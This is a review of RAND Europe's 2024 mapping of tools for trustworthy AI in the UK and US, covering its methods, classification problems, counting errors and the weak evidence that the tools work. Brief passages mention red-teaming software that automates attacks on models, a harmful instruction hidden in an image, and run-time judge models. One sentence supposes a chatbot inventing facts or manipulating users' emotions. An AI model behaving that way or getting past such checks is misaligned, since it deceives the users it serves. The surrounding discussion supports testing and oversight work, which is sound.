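# RAND Europe's 2024 mapping of tools for trustworthy AI in the UK and the US

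## What RAND Europe was asked to study and how it worked

*Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI in the UK and the US* is a research report on "tools", its term for the practical means that developers, companies and public bodies use to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems trustworthy. It lists 233 of them, from software that tests a model for bias to codes of conduct and training courses. Salil Gunashekar, Henri van Soest, Michelle Qu and three colleagues wrote the report for RAND Europe, a not-for-profit policy research organisation and the European arm of the RAND Corporation. They did the research between November 2023 and January 2024. The report came out in May 2024, according to *Circle of trust*, their short summary for the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The text mentions events as late as April 2024, but the list of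 tools stops in mid-January.

The British Embassy in Washington commissioned the study through the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The team had to find examples of tools in the UK and the US, identify what helps or hinders alignment between them, and suggest actions for policymakers. The evidence was meant to inform later cooperation between the two governments. The views in the study are the authors' own and not official policy.

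The UK also had a commercial interest in such cooperation. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, points out that British firms need to show that they manage AI risks in ways that trading partners abroad understand. Policymakers call this interoperability, which means that people working under one country's rules can understand and use another's tools and test results.

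### The problem: principles without instructions

The European Commission and the OECD issued principles for AI in 2019, UNESCO followed in 2021, and the UK and US governments published several documents of their own in 2022 and 2023. Gunashekar and colleagues argue that these texts describe desirable outcomes, such as safety, fairness and privacy, without specific guidance on how to reach them. The UK government similarly describes principles as the "what" and tools as the "how". A company that agrees its recruitment software should be fair, for example, still has to decide what to measure, on which data, and how large a difference between groups of applicants it will tolerate.

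The complaint is a little too sweeping, because at least one of the frameworks came with a first attempt at a tool. The European guidelines, which an expert group wrote for the Commission, end with an assessment list for developers and deployers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Commission planned to pilot that list in summer 2019, and the group was to review it in early 2020. But a checklist is still far from a working test, and the gap that the RAND team describes does exist.

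The team used four existing sets of principles to decide what "trustworthy" should cover: those in the UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European guidelines and the OECD's AI Principles. The table arranges the principles by subject. A dash means that a list has no separate heading for that subject.

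| Subject | UK government: five principles | NIST: seven characteristics | European Commission: seven requirements | OECD: five principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, security and robustness | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety |
| Openness | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
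| Fairness | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Accountability | Accountability and governance | Accountable and transparent (as above) | Accountability | Accountability |
| Privacy | – | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | – |
| Human control | – | – | Human agency and oversight | – |
| Challenging a decision | Contestability and redress | – | – | – |
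| Society and environment | – | – | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

All four lists cover safety, openness, fairness and accountability. Some of their differences are only in how they group topics. The OECD places privacy under human-centred values and the right to challenge an outcome under transparency, while the European guidelines treat redress as part of fairness. The lists also differ in what they cover and emphasise. Three of NIST's seven headings concern whether a system works, stays safe and withstands attack, and none is devoted to the environment or economic inequality. The European list is the widest. Its seven requirements rest on four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and the expert group also wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Each of the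 four bodies defines fairness differently.

NIST also says the most about how the items relate to one another. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework that sets out the seven characteristics, treats validity and reliability as the base, because a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. The characteristics can also conflict. Where data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. According to NIST, measurement can reveal such a trade-off, but people have to resolve it by judging which values matter most in the setting. Most tools address only one or a few characteristics, so an organisation could apply several good ones and still have a system that fails on another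 characteristic. NIST has since begun revising the framework.

### Definitions

Gunashekar and colleagues call an AI system trustworthy when people can reliably develop and deploy it "without adverse consequences to individuals, groups or society". They acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. Few technologies of any kind would meet theirs if it were read strictly, and the team never applied it to a particular system. They used the four lists to decide what to look for, and read them broadly to catch many kinds of tool.

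*Circle of trust* observes that people may well trust an untrustworthy system if its shortcomings are hard to see. A tool that only made customers feel more confident would therefore not make the system itself more trustworthy.

In the report, a tool for trustworthy AI is a method, technique, mechanism or practice that helps to measure, evaluate, communicate or improve the trustworthiness of an AI system. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online collection on which the team relied heavily, uses "tools" just as broadly, for "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", including staff workshops. The OECD sorts tools into technical, procedural and educational ones, and the RAND team adopted the same three categories. The boundary of the definition is unclear in one place, because the team counts some high-level ethical guidelines as tools even though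 it also says that nobody can apply such guidelines directly in practice.

The UK government uses the term "AI assurance", which is narrower than "tools for trustworthy AI". Assurance began in accountancy, and for AI the government defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Measuring means gathering data on how the system performs. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a published standard. The findings can be communicated through an internal report, a public statement or, eventually, a certificate.

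A bias audit shows how assurance and technical standards fit together. The auditor checks a system's input data and its decisions for unfair differences. Before starting, the auditor needs an agreed definition of "bias", a way to measure it, and a threshold for how much is acceptable. Technical standards can supply all three. The government's view is that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

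The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. An algorithm that removes bias from a dataset is a tool in RAND's sense because it improves a system, but on its own it does not measure or communicate anything. The UK guide makes the difference less clear by noting that people commonly call assurance techniques and standards "tools for trustworthy AI". This can confuse comparisons between British policy documents and the RAND list, which is broader.

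### How the team built the list

In 2022, RAND Europe completed a related study for Microsoft on labels, codes of conduct and other voluntary schemes for AI. Gunashekar was the only author who worked on both studies. The earlier study also combined a document review, a crowdsourcing exercise and interviews. In it, RAND Europe warned of "a fragmented ecosystem" unless the schemes were better coordinated, and called for their effects to be evaluated over time.

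The 2024 study began with three scoping consultations with AI experts at the RAND Corporation, held by email or video call. The experts gave the team an initial overview of the field and suggested people to interview and articles to read.

Next came the search for tools. The team went through four kinds of source:

- the OECD Catalogue
- the UK government's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques
- toolkits from technology companies, among them Microsoft, IBM and Google
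- targeted Google searches.

The researchers recorded each tool's name, developer, country, date of development, type, aim, stage of development and intended audience in a spreadsheet, along with a short description. This spreadsheet, which they call the longlist, accompanies the report.

The list depended partly on how tools get into the first two sources. The Catalogue grew out of a framework for comparing tools in the OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI* (June 2021). Anyone may submit an entry. According to the OECD's current description of the process, software also collects AI projects automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picks the most popular ones by how often other users have copied or bookmarked them. (The OECD gives the cut-off as the top 1 per cent in one passage and the top 10 per cent in another.) ChatGPT then fills in some of the descriptive fields,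 such as which principle a tool serves and who might use it, and a review follows. OECD staff check submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but the OECD says on the same page that it has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools. A project can therefore enter the Catalogue because it is popular, without evidence that it makes any system more trustworthy. The OECD is still adding tools, including an American toolkit for governing AI releases on 27 August 2026.

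A unit of DSIT, now named the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, built the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* with the trade association techUK and published it in June 2023. It consists of case studies in which organisations describe how they have used a technique in practice, each matched to the UK's five principles. It also carries a warning that inclusion is not an endorsement. The two collections are not independent, because the Portfolio is a partner of the Catalogue and the OECD arranged to feature its case studies there. Unlike the Portfolio, the Catalogue also takes in popular open-source code.

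During the search, the team invited 64 experts in the UK, the US and the European Union to add examples to a shared online template, aiming to catch tools that the databases had missed. It identified the experts through RAND's staff expertise and wider networks. Ten people responded, or about 16 per cent, so the exercise can have filled only some of the gaps.

The team also held ten interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees came from universities, industry, government and the third sector. Some had a connection to a tool on the list, and others knew the field more generally. The researchers asked what "trustworthy AI" meant to them, what made tools hard to develop or use, and where the UK and the US might work together. Gunashekar and colleagues cite the interviewees anonymously by number, so readers can see how many support a statement, and sometimes very few do. In the passage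 on the toolkits of large US technology companies, every interview citation includes the same person, and only one includes a second.

Last, the researchers cleaned the spreadsheet, filled gaps where they could, and looked for patterns and contrasts between the two countries. The core team did this through discussion and incorporated the interviewees' comments. Where a source was unclear, they classified the tool according to their "best understanding". They report no second, independent classification of the entries, so readers cannot tell how often two researchers would have put the same tool in the same category.

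### The limits the authors state

RAND Europe acknowledges most of the study's weaknesses. The team had about eight weeks, over the end-of-year holidays, and calls the work a rapid scoping study. It looked only at the UK and the US. It interviewed a small number of people, which narrowed the range of views, and could not independently verify everything they said. Some entries in the longlist may rest on out-of-date information, because the researchers took the details from their sources as they found them.

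RAND Europe is nonetheless confident that it gives "a fair and relatively holistic picture" of the two countries, because it considers its databases comprehensive and current. That confidence is reasonable for the variety of tools that exist. The databases are weaker support for claims about proportions, because even a large database can over-represent one kind of tool.

RAND Europe describes the list as a snapshot of illustrative cases and did not intend it to be exhaustive or definitive. It did not evaluate the effectiveness of any tool on the list.

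## How the report classifies and counts the tools

The three categories in the RAND list come from a framework that an OECD working group developed between February 2020 and March 2021. The group's co-chairs came from the US State Department, Microsoft and IBM. In June 2020 the group surveyed existing initiatives and received 75 submissions, about half of them from the private sector. The expert reviewers struggled to compare them because some offered a reusable method and others only described an AI system in use, such as one that detects fraud. The OECD therefore limited "tool" to instruments and structured methods that other people can apply, and sorted tools by approach.

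| Category | Purpose | Types in the OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Deals with a specific problem in an AI system, such as bias or weak security | Toolkits and other software; technical documentation; technical certification; technical standards; product development and lifecycle tools; technical validation tools |
| Procedural | Guides an organisation through a process | Guidelines; governance frameworks; product development and lifecycle tools; risk management tools; codes of conduct for a sector; collective agreements; certification; process documentation; process standards |
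| Educational | Informs or trains people who build, use or are affected by AI | Change management; awareness building; guidance on inclusive design; teaching materials and training programmes |

Standards can be technical or procedural. The OECD gives an example of each, both from the engineering body IEEE. The technical standard defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and the procedural one helps engineers assess how a product affects human well-being. In certification, an independent body tests a product, service or organisation against a standard and attests that it complies.

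The 2021 framework has no type for audits, although Gunashekar and colleagues count "audit processes" separately. The search page of the UK government's Portfolio, *AI assurance techniques*, lists eleven kinds of technique, including bias audits and compliance audits. DSIT defines a compliance audit as a review of whether a company follows its own policies, outside regulations or the law. Some entries in the Portfolio are commercial services. In *Holistic AI* (2023), for instance, the company of that name offers audits by its own team, which can examine one type of risk in depth or cover five.

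### Examples from companies

IBM's "360" toolkits are the largest family of tools the RAND team describes. AI Fairness 360 is open-source software for finding and reducing unwanted bias in datasets and models. According to the OECD, it contained about 70 metrics and 10 algorithms in 2021. For example, a developer can measure the difference in approval rates between two groups of applicants, apply one of the algorithms, and measure again.

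Four other IBM toolkits deal with privacy, explanations, uncertainty and attacks. The last, Adversarial Robustness 360, helps developers test and defend a model against altered inputs that mislead it, corrupted training data, and attempts to extract data. The sixth, AI FactSheets 360, provides templates for recording important facts about a model.

Gunashekar and colleagues describe such toolkits as "wrappers" around many separate tests. Users choose the tests they want, run them on a model and receive a kind of report card. The companies also build custom versions for clients with unusual systems or uses, such as military targeting. The team says these companies have a head start because they often develop AI models themselves and can fund research from commercial income.

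Microsoft's Counterfit, a narrower technical tool, is a command-line program that automates attacks on AI models so that engineers can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It works much like the attack software that cybersecurity professionals use.

The team also looked at companies outside the technology industry. Comcast, a US telecommunications company, wrote a set of security and privacy requirements called Project Guardrail. Every AI application at Comcast must meet a baseline, with extra requirements for models that keep learning and for models that interact with users. Rolls-Royce created its Aletheia Framework to guide developers, executives and boards through 32 aspects of social impact, trust, transparency and governance. It used the framework internally before making it public. The RAND team finds these examples especially useful for judging practical effects because they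 developed from existing working processes. They are also the only two examples the team describes for its finding that "some non-AI companies" write their own guidelines.

### Tools that are hard to classify

The OECD lists certification under both technical and procedural tools, and does the same with product development and lifecycle tools. It also splits documentation tools between the two categories. Its examples class Google's Model Card Toolkit, which sets out the essential facts about a model, as technical, but class two similar tools, Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets (for data) and IBM's FactSheets 360 (for models), as procedural. The RAND team describes FactSheets alongside IBM's other toolkits without giving its category.

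The same tool sometimes appears under different categories. The OECD lists Negotia, a system for governing AI in workplaces, as procedural in one table and educational in another. The makers of the seven tools that the OECD describes in detail, including Negotia, chose the categories themselves.

The problem has continued in the OECD's online Catalogue. In August 2026 it contained two entries for GovAI, an Australian government platform, one labelled technical and the other educational. A risk management framework uploaded the same month had all three labels. The Catalogue also listed software that finds unusual water use in Amazon's buildings, the sort of AI application that the 2021 definition was meant to exclude. These entries are later than the RAND list, but they show how much a tool's inclusion and classification depend on the person who fills in the form.

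Gunashekar and colleagues define procedural tools as compliance-based solutions in which people evaluate and "red-team" AI models. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Counterfit does this, yet they classify it as a technical tool. The definition and the classification are consistent if the software is a technical tool and a company's rule that staff must use it before each release is a procedural one, but the definition does not make that distinction. In their later summary for the OECD, they leave out red-teaming and describe procedural tools as operational guidance, which is clearer and closer to the original framework.

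High-level principles fit even less well, because nobody can apply them directly. One of the team's examples is the Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society by AI4People, an international consortium of researchers. Its five principles are to do good, avoid harm, preserve human autonomy, act justly, and make AI decisions understandable. It is also unclear why the framework should count as British or American, since the consortium is international and the framework was published in Brussels.

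### The counts

The longlist contains 233 tools: 163 associated with the US, 66 with the UK, and 4 that organisations in the two countries developed together. The table gives the main counts, with percentages of each country's total calculated from them. A few of these percentages differ from the ones RAND printed.

| | US (163 tools) | UK (66 tools) | Total stated by RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 119 (73%) | 37 (56%) | 155 |
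| Procedural | 49 (30%) | 38 (58%) | 87 |
| Educational | 16 (10%) | 8 (12%) | 19 |
| Toolkits or software | 115 (71%) | 23 (35%) | 138 |
| Audit processes | 5 (3%) | 13 (20%) | 18 |
| Academic involvement | 45 (28%) | 6 (9%) | – |

The UK list is almost evenly divided, with 38 procedural tools and 37 technical ones, so it is "more procedural" only in comparison with the US list. The US list still has more procedural tools in total. Audit processes are the exception, since the UK list has more than twice as many despite being much shorter.

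The team linked 93 tools to fairness, 74 to accountability and 16 to sustainability. These figures overlap because a tool can serve several aims. The team used twelve headings for the aims but gave numbers for only these three, and two of the headings, "transparency" and "transparency and explainability", are hard to tell apart. Readers therefore cannot work out which aims the fewest tools serve, although sustainability is clearly uncommon.

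The report classifies the tools by maturity: 75 were under development, 111 had been used in multiple projects, and the rest were at the product stage or existed only in a published document. Use in multiple projects is evidence of adoption, not effectiveness.

Universities developed 45 of the US tools, alone or with partners such as companies and non-profit organisations. The report's examples include collaborations between Microsoft Research and the University of Pennsylvania and between Google and New York University. The Google example is AdaNet, a method for learning the structure of a neural network, so the count includes some fairly general machine-learning research. In the UK, the team found six academic tools and only one case of a university working with outside partners.

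### Errors in the arithmetic

Gunashekar and colleagues explain that one tool can belong to several categories, which is why the category totals of 155, 87 and 19 add up to 261, more than the 233 tools counted. That does not explain a total that is smaller than its own parts.

The clearest inconsistency is in the counts of educational tools. The report lists 16 for the US and 8 for the UK, which makes 24, but gives a total of 19. Even if all four joint tools were counted in both countries' figures, removing the duplicates would leave 20, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

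The gap is smaller for technical tools, where the two countries' figures, 119 and 37, add up to 156 but the report gives a total of 155. Counting one joint tool under both countries would explain the difference. But the report also counts four joint tools separately, which suggests that neither country's figures include them. In that case, no category's total is large enough to include any joint tools.

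Some percentages are wrong too. The report gives 5 and 13 of 18 audit processes as 32 and 68 per cent, but the correct figures are 28 and 72. The printed figures would be correct for 6 and 13 out of 19. The US percentages for technical tools (72), educational tools (9) and academic involvement (27) are each about one point too low. The team may have removed a few entries late in the work without updating every figure, though nothing in the text confirms this.

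The main comparisons would hold even if some tools were misclassified. About 18 of the UK's 38 procedural tools would have to be misclassified for its share of such tools to equal that of the US. The UK would need about 12 more academic tools to match the US share, and it would still lead on audits if the US had six. The figures for educational tools are too uncertain and too similar to show anything about the two countries except that both have few of them.

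### Differences between countries or between sources

RAND's project page and the authors' OECD summary both repeat that the US is more technical and the UK more procedural. This is true of the longlist but may be less true of the countries themselves, because the team searched for American and British tools in different places.

The company toolkits that the team names as sources came from the American companies Microsoft, IBM and Google. The OECD's Catalogue probably also raised the share of software tools. The OECD now describes most of the Catalogue's technical tools as popular open-source projects from GitHub. This may have been less true when the RAND team searched in January 2024, since in 2021 the OECD was only considering automatic collection. But many of the technical tools in the OECD's 2020 survey already came from the same three companies, while governments and trade unions contributed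 more of the procedural ones.

For the UK, the RAND team had the Portfolio, a government collection devoted to assurance. The unit responsible for it, then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), wanted to encourage a British assurance industry. *From principles to practice* (2023), CDEI's announcement of the Portfolio, suggested that the market could be worth nearly £4 billion. After the first round of case studies, CDEI invited organisations to submit more. Many of the techniques it looks for, such as compliance audits, impact assessments and certification, are mainly processes. The RAND team names no equivalent American collection among its sources.

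The Portfolio was large enough to affect the British count. It opened with fourteen case studies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. Holistic AI reports that five of its products joined in September 2023. *8 Advai use-cases selected for CDEI AI Assurance portal* (Carruthers, 2023) announced eight more entries in December, from the assurance company Advai, while the RAND team was at work. The total of at least 27 entries is equal to 41 per cent of the British list, but Gunashekar and colleagues do not say how many they included.

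If all 27 were on the list as British tools and were only procedural, removing them would leave 39 British tools, 11 of them procedural. That is 28 per cent, slightly below the American share. The real effect is probably smaller, because the Portfolio also accepts technical methods such as performance testing and formal verification, and the team may have left some entries out.

There is also good reason to think part of the difference is real. The Catalogue was open to both British and American software, yet the team found only 23 British toolkits or software products, compared with 115 American ones. Most of the large companies that build both AI models and the software for testing them are in the US. A fairer test would compare only the two countries' entries in the Catalogue. The longlist's fields for country, type of tool and links to further information would help with this.

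Similarly, a low academic share on the British list does not show that British universities do little work on trustworthy AI, because the Portfolio's case studies suit companies with clients better than researchers with a new algorithm.

The team suggests that the small share of procedural tools in the US may partly reflect cultural differences and weaker support there for certification than for technical solutions. It cites one interviewee for this and acknowledges that it could not verify the idea without studying the tools more closely. The explanation is plausible for certification, but the OECD's procedural category has eight other types, including guidelines and governance frameworks, and weak support for certification would not explain a shortage of those.

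### What counts as one tool

The RAND team notes that the total of 233 includes both single tools and toolkits that contain several others. IBM's family of tools could count as one tool or as six. If every metric and algorithm counted separately, AI Fairness 360 alone would add about 80.

It is also unclear how to count some of the British tools. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, had four products in the Portfolio. The pages for its Enzai Compliance Assessment Tool and Enzai AI Governance Hub both link to a single Catalogue entry for the whole platform. Holistic AI's five products were in the Catalogue before they joined the Portfolio, so a researcher combining the two collections could count them twice. The report gives no rule for counting product families or duplicates.

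Enzai, Holistic AI and Advai together had 17 Portfolio entries. If the team listed all 17 separately as procedural British tools, counting each company's products as one tool would cut the British list to 52, of which 24, or 46 per cent, would be procedural. That is still well above the American 30 per cent, so how the team counted related products matters less to the comparison than its choice of sources.

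The total depends heavily on how a tool is defined and what the databases contain at the time of the search. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) analysed 435 tools for auditing AI, whereas the RAND list has 18 audit processes. These figures are compatible because Ojewale and colleagues looked for anything that helps people carry out audits, including software toolkits for measuring bias, which need not be audit processes themselves. After the RAND team had finished its search, the UK's AI Standards Hub began adding technical standards to the OECD Catalogue (Khullar, *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*), so the same search would now find more standards even if nobody had written any new ones.

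Gunashekar and colleagues treat the count of 233 tools as a sign of "a potentially fragmented landscape", but a high count is weak evidence of fragmentation. Six IBM toolkits that each deal with a different problem may work well together, and even two rival definitions of bias could cause confusion. To show fragmentation, the team would have needed to find out which tools duplicate or contradict one another.

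## Whether the tools have been shown to work

Gunashekar and colleagues found little evidence that anyone formally assesses the quality or effectiveness of tools for trustworthy AI, including after release. Developers and users had published little about their experiences with the tools. The team also found no systematic evaluation of groups of similar tools, which could have shown what makes them succeed or fail.

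This is the most important gap the report identifies, because sharing tools between countries is only useful if the tools work. The report offers little direct evidence for it. It cites two of its ten interviewees on the lack of formal assessment and two others on the lack of comparisons, and its eight-week study could easily have missed some evaluations. But more detailed studies reached similar conclusions.

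### What a catalogue entry leaves open

A catalogue entry shows that a tool exists, but not whether people use it, whether its measurements are right, or whether it does any good. The table separates these questions, using a toolkit for finding bias in recruitment software as an example.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool exist? | A working copy, document or service | A company can download the toolkit |
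| Do people use it? | User numbers, or studies of workplaces | Software teams run it before each release |
| Does it measure what it claims to measure? | Tests on known cases, and a check that the measure suits the purpose | The bias score rises when the software treats equally qualified applicants differently |
| Does using it make a system more trustworthy? | A comparison of similar teams or systems with and without the tool | Fewer qualified applicants lose out because of their sex or race |

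In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) call a tool effective if using it causes the outcome its makers want in a given setting. This definition corresponds to the last row. Effectiveness is different from usability, which is how easily people can work with a tool.

Berman and colleagues began with 243 tools, chose 27 of different types and origins, and read 37 publications about them. Most of the evaluations tested usability, usually in small studies outside the workplace. In a typical study, a participant tries out a toolkit alone and thinks aloud. This can reveal that a chart is confusing, but not what happens when the toolkit finds a problem a week before a product launch. The sample was not random, so its proportions can't be generalized to all tools. But the researchers tried to include widely adopted tools, and the evidence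 for obscure ones is probably weaker.

### How much people use the tools

Even with that preference for popular tools, Berman and colleagues found no evidence of use for 7 of the 27. Developers rarely publish figures such as monthly users, so the researchers relied on indirect signs, including academic citations and copies made on GitHub.

The size of the OECD Catalogue doesn't show how much its tools are used. It contained 939 tools on 31 July 2025, according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from Responsible AI UK, which coordinates academic work on AI nationally. The total had been above 1,000 before the OECD withdrew some entries at its latest review. The OECD removes any entry that nobody has updated for two years, so it could drop a good tool that needs no changes and keep a poor one whose developer updates the entry. It added at least twenty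 tools between 3 June and 27 August 2026. The OECD acknowledges that it is hard to find tools and harder to know which are most effective.

RAi UK saw little evidence that companies use any of the Catalogue's tools widely. At a workshop it held in April 2025, people from government, industry and research discussed why. Many companies see no clear legal requirement to use a toolkit, or fear that new rules and technology will soon make it outdated. Others cannot tell which one to choose, and small firms lack the time and money. Developers also build most toolkits with little input from users. The workshop is better evidence for these reasons than for how widely companies use the tools, which would take a survey of companies to measure.

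Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, are more positive. They reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. Before 2022, participants often knew little about toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. Studies since 2023 have found people using and adapting them at work. Five of the nine authors work for Microsoft, which has an interest in Fairlearn's success, although the review discusses the toolkits' failings frankly.

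The two accounts can both be true, because a few well-known toolkits can gain users while hundreds of other tools have hardly any. People may also use tools without following a common method. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 AI auditors in which 62 per cent used existing tools but only 7 per cent used a standardised framework for the audit as a whole.

### Whether the measurements are right

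The RAND team found few assessments of such tools. In one, from 2020, the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, examined tools for auditing AI in recruitment and judged that many were not robust enough to ensure compliance with UK equality law or good practice.

One weakness was that the tools typically measured bias at a single point, whereas its effects need monitoring over time. A hiring system might select men and women at equal rates when audited but not a year later, because different people are applying or the employer has retrained it on recent hires. Repeated audits would catch such changes, but they would not address the institute's wider objection that applying technical tools mechanically cannot safeguard equality. For example, British law allows some unequal outcomes if an employer can justify them, and a bias score cannot be used to decide whether the justification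 is good enough.

Official guidance can also spread measures beyond the setting for which their designers intended them. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, report that more than 38 per cent of the AI governance tools they examined in detail had this kind of problem. The figure means 7 tools out of 18. They looked at more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international bodies, and 18 fully met their definition of a governance tool. A tool counted towards the seven if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated any of three methods:

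- **The four-fifths rule.** American guidelines for employers from 1978 compare the rates at which groups of applicants succeed. If a company hires 50 per cent of male applicants, hiring fewer than 40 per cent of female applicants is evidence of adverse impact. US officials treat the rule as a first check, but programmers have built its 80 per cent threshold into software that people use outside hiring and outside the US.
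- **SHAP and LIME.** These two methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Many researchers doubt that they work well for complex models.

The seven tools were Chile's standard terms for buying AI, a data science toolkit from the Inter-American Development Bank, an Indian government paper on responsible AI, a fairness methodology from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, Singapore's AI Verify software, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, and the OECD Catalogue. The Catalogue counted as one tool, although Kaye and Dixon list 15 entries in it that use such methods (elsewhere they say "at least 12").

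The 38 per cent figure is easy to misread because it counts a passing mention of a doubtful measure the same as a built-in method. The American framework is among the seven because it names AI Fairness 360 as an example, and one of that toolkit's algorithms draws on research that uses the 80 per cent threshold. Chile's terms mention LIME, yet Kaye praised Chile's approach in an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, because it lets public buyers, rather than sellers, decide how to measure fairness. The review shows how easily doubtful measures enter official guidance, but it does not show that 38 per cent of tools fail. It is also weak evidence of the rate on the RAND list, since only one of the seven tools is American and none is British.

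Better measures may not be available yet. Hendrix quotes Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, as saying that many questions about how to measure AI are "still unsolved research". She explained that NIST traditionally tested technology in a laboratory, but that this is not enough for AI because its effects depend on the people and surroundings involved.

### Whether systems improve

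Even a sound measure can do harm when people misuse it, because it can make them more confident in a system without improving it. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to justify their model. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' sex from the data, which often fails because other details, such as job history, can reveal it. Data scientists also trusted charts from explanation tools that they did not fully understand, and so explained away suspicious behaviour in a model.

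Ojewale and colleagues studied what an audit needs besides measurement. They held 27 interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations who audit AI or build auditing tools. They also sorted the available tools by stage of the audit. One version of their paper covers 390 tools and another covers the 435 mentioned earlier. In the smaller set, nearly half the tools help auditors set standards and about 30 per cent analyse a system's performance. Fewer than 50 help discover harms. About a dozen support campaigns for change after an audit, and only two help communicate its results.

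Poor access to data was one of the interviewees' most frequent complaints. Companies can decide which outsiders see their systems, and one auditor said they usually admit people willing to praise the technology. Journalists and researchers often had to write their own programs to collect data, and these broke whenever a website changed. An accurate bias metric is of little use to an auditor who cannot get the data. The interviewees came mainly from North America and from the researchers' own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

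Experiments that could isolate a tool's effect are very rare. Of the 161 studies in the Deng and colleagues review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. (The review excludes purely technical tests of software.)

RAi UK describes a small trial at Kainos, a British technology firm, with the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Warwick. The tool was a set of cards on 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions and suggested actions. The researchers assessed what Kainos's delivery managers already knew, gave them the cards to use in their projects and surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards, which prompted their teams to ask whether AI was the right choice for a task. They also said that the cards took extra time and that they were unsure how clients would react. Kainos concluded that the approach might not speed up a project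 but could improve the outcome.

This is encouraging evidence of usability, but managers' opinions cannot show whether the resulting AI systems were any safer or fairer. The organisations involved were also not neutral, because RAi UK funded the trial and Nottingham had helped to develop the cards. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper about engaging less committed staff, points out that motivated practitioners are more likely to volunteer for evaluations of such tools. A tool that does well in these evaluations may therefore do worse in an ordinary team.

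### General-purpose models and agents

Several of the RAND team's interviewees said that multimodal foundation models had made trustworthiness harder to ensure. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and a multimodal one handles several kinds of material, such as text and images. Tools existed for text generation and for image recognition, but a model that combines the two behaves in more complicated ways. For instance, a tester who checks its written answers and image labels separately could miss a harmful instruction hidden in a photograph.

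AI also develops so quickly that a newer model may replace the one under test before a slow evaluation ends. The RAND report cites only one interviewee for this, but the problem is real. The review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers studies only up to August 2025, so it includes little evidence on the latest systems.

The same interviewee suggested general frameworks that would apply to any model. These would go out of date more slowly but might be too vague to help. More than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed already describe tools and guidance as too abstract for real projects.

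How well the toolkits on the RAND list suit the models of 2026 depends on the task. A company that uses a general-purpose model to accept or reject job applications can still compare acceptance rates between groups, because each decision can be counted. A chatbot's answers are harder to score. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a "fair" output when a model can produce almost anything and the affected groups are unclear. Standard fairness software was designed for classification and has few ways to assess whole conversations, in which a chatbot might invent facts or manipulate a user's emotions. Companies that build on another firm's model also know less about the data behind it.

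Scoring single outputs is even less adequate for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can operate other software, because each step may look acceptable even when the result is harmful. The older toolkits also do not cover some risks of general-purpose models. A June 2026 entry in the OECD Catalogue describes how Amazon assessed its multimodal model Nova Premier for its potential to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. IBM did not build its six toolkits to test for such abilities.

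Newer tools fill part of the gap. The summer 2026 additions to the OECD Catalogue include a scanner for weaknesses in large language models and a Salesforce benchmark for agents that manage customer relations. Another addition, the French program GovLLM, uses a panel of small language models to judge each response from an AI system while it is in use. Continuous checks avoid the weakness of a one-time test, but someone still has to show that the judges are accurate. The Catalogue's short descriptions explain what these tools do but give no evidence of how well they work.

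### Action 4: assess some of the tools

The fourth of the RAND report's six recommendations is to encourage assessment as part of developing and using tools. Gunashekar and colleagues want to know whether each tool improves the aspect of trustworthiness it addresses, whether the tools together improve trustworthiness overall, and whether "increased trust" lasts. Lasting trust is a poor test because trust can be misplaced.

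The RAND team acknowledges that formally assessing every tool might take too many resources. For example, following each of the 233 tools for eight weeks, as in the Kainos trial, would take about 36 years if researchers studied them one at a time. The team therefore proposes that the UK and the US consider assessing subsets of tools, formally or informally, through methods such as user feedback and researchers' observations. Governments could also encourage developers to publish more about their tests before release and to take part in assessments afterwards.

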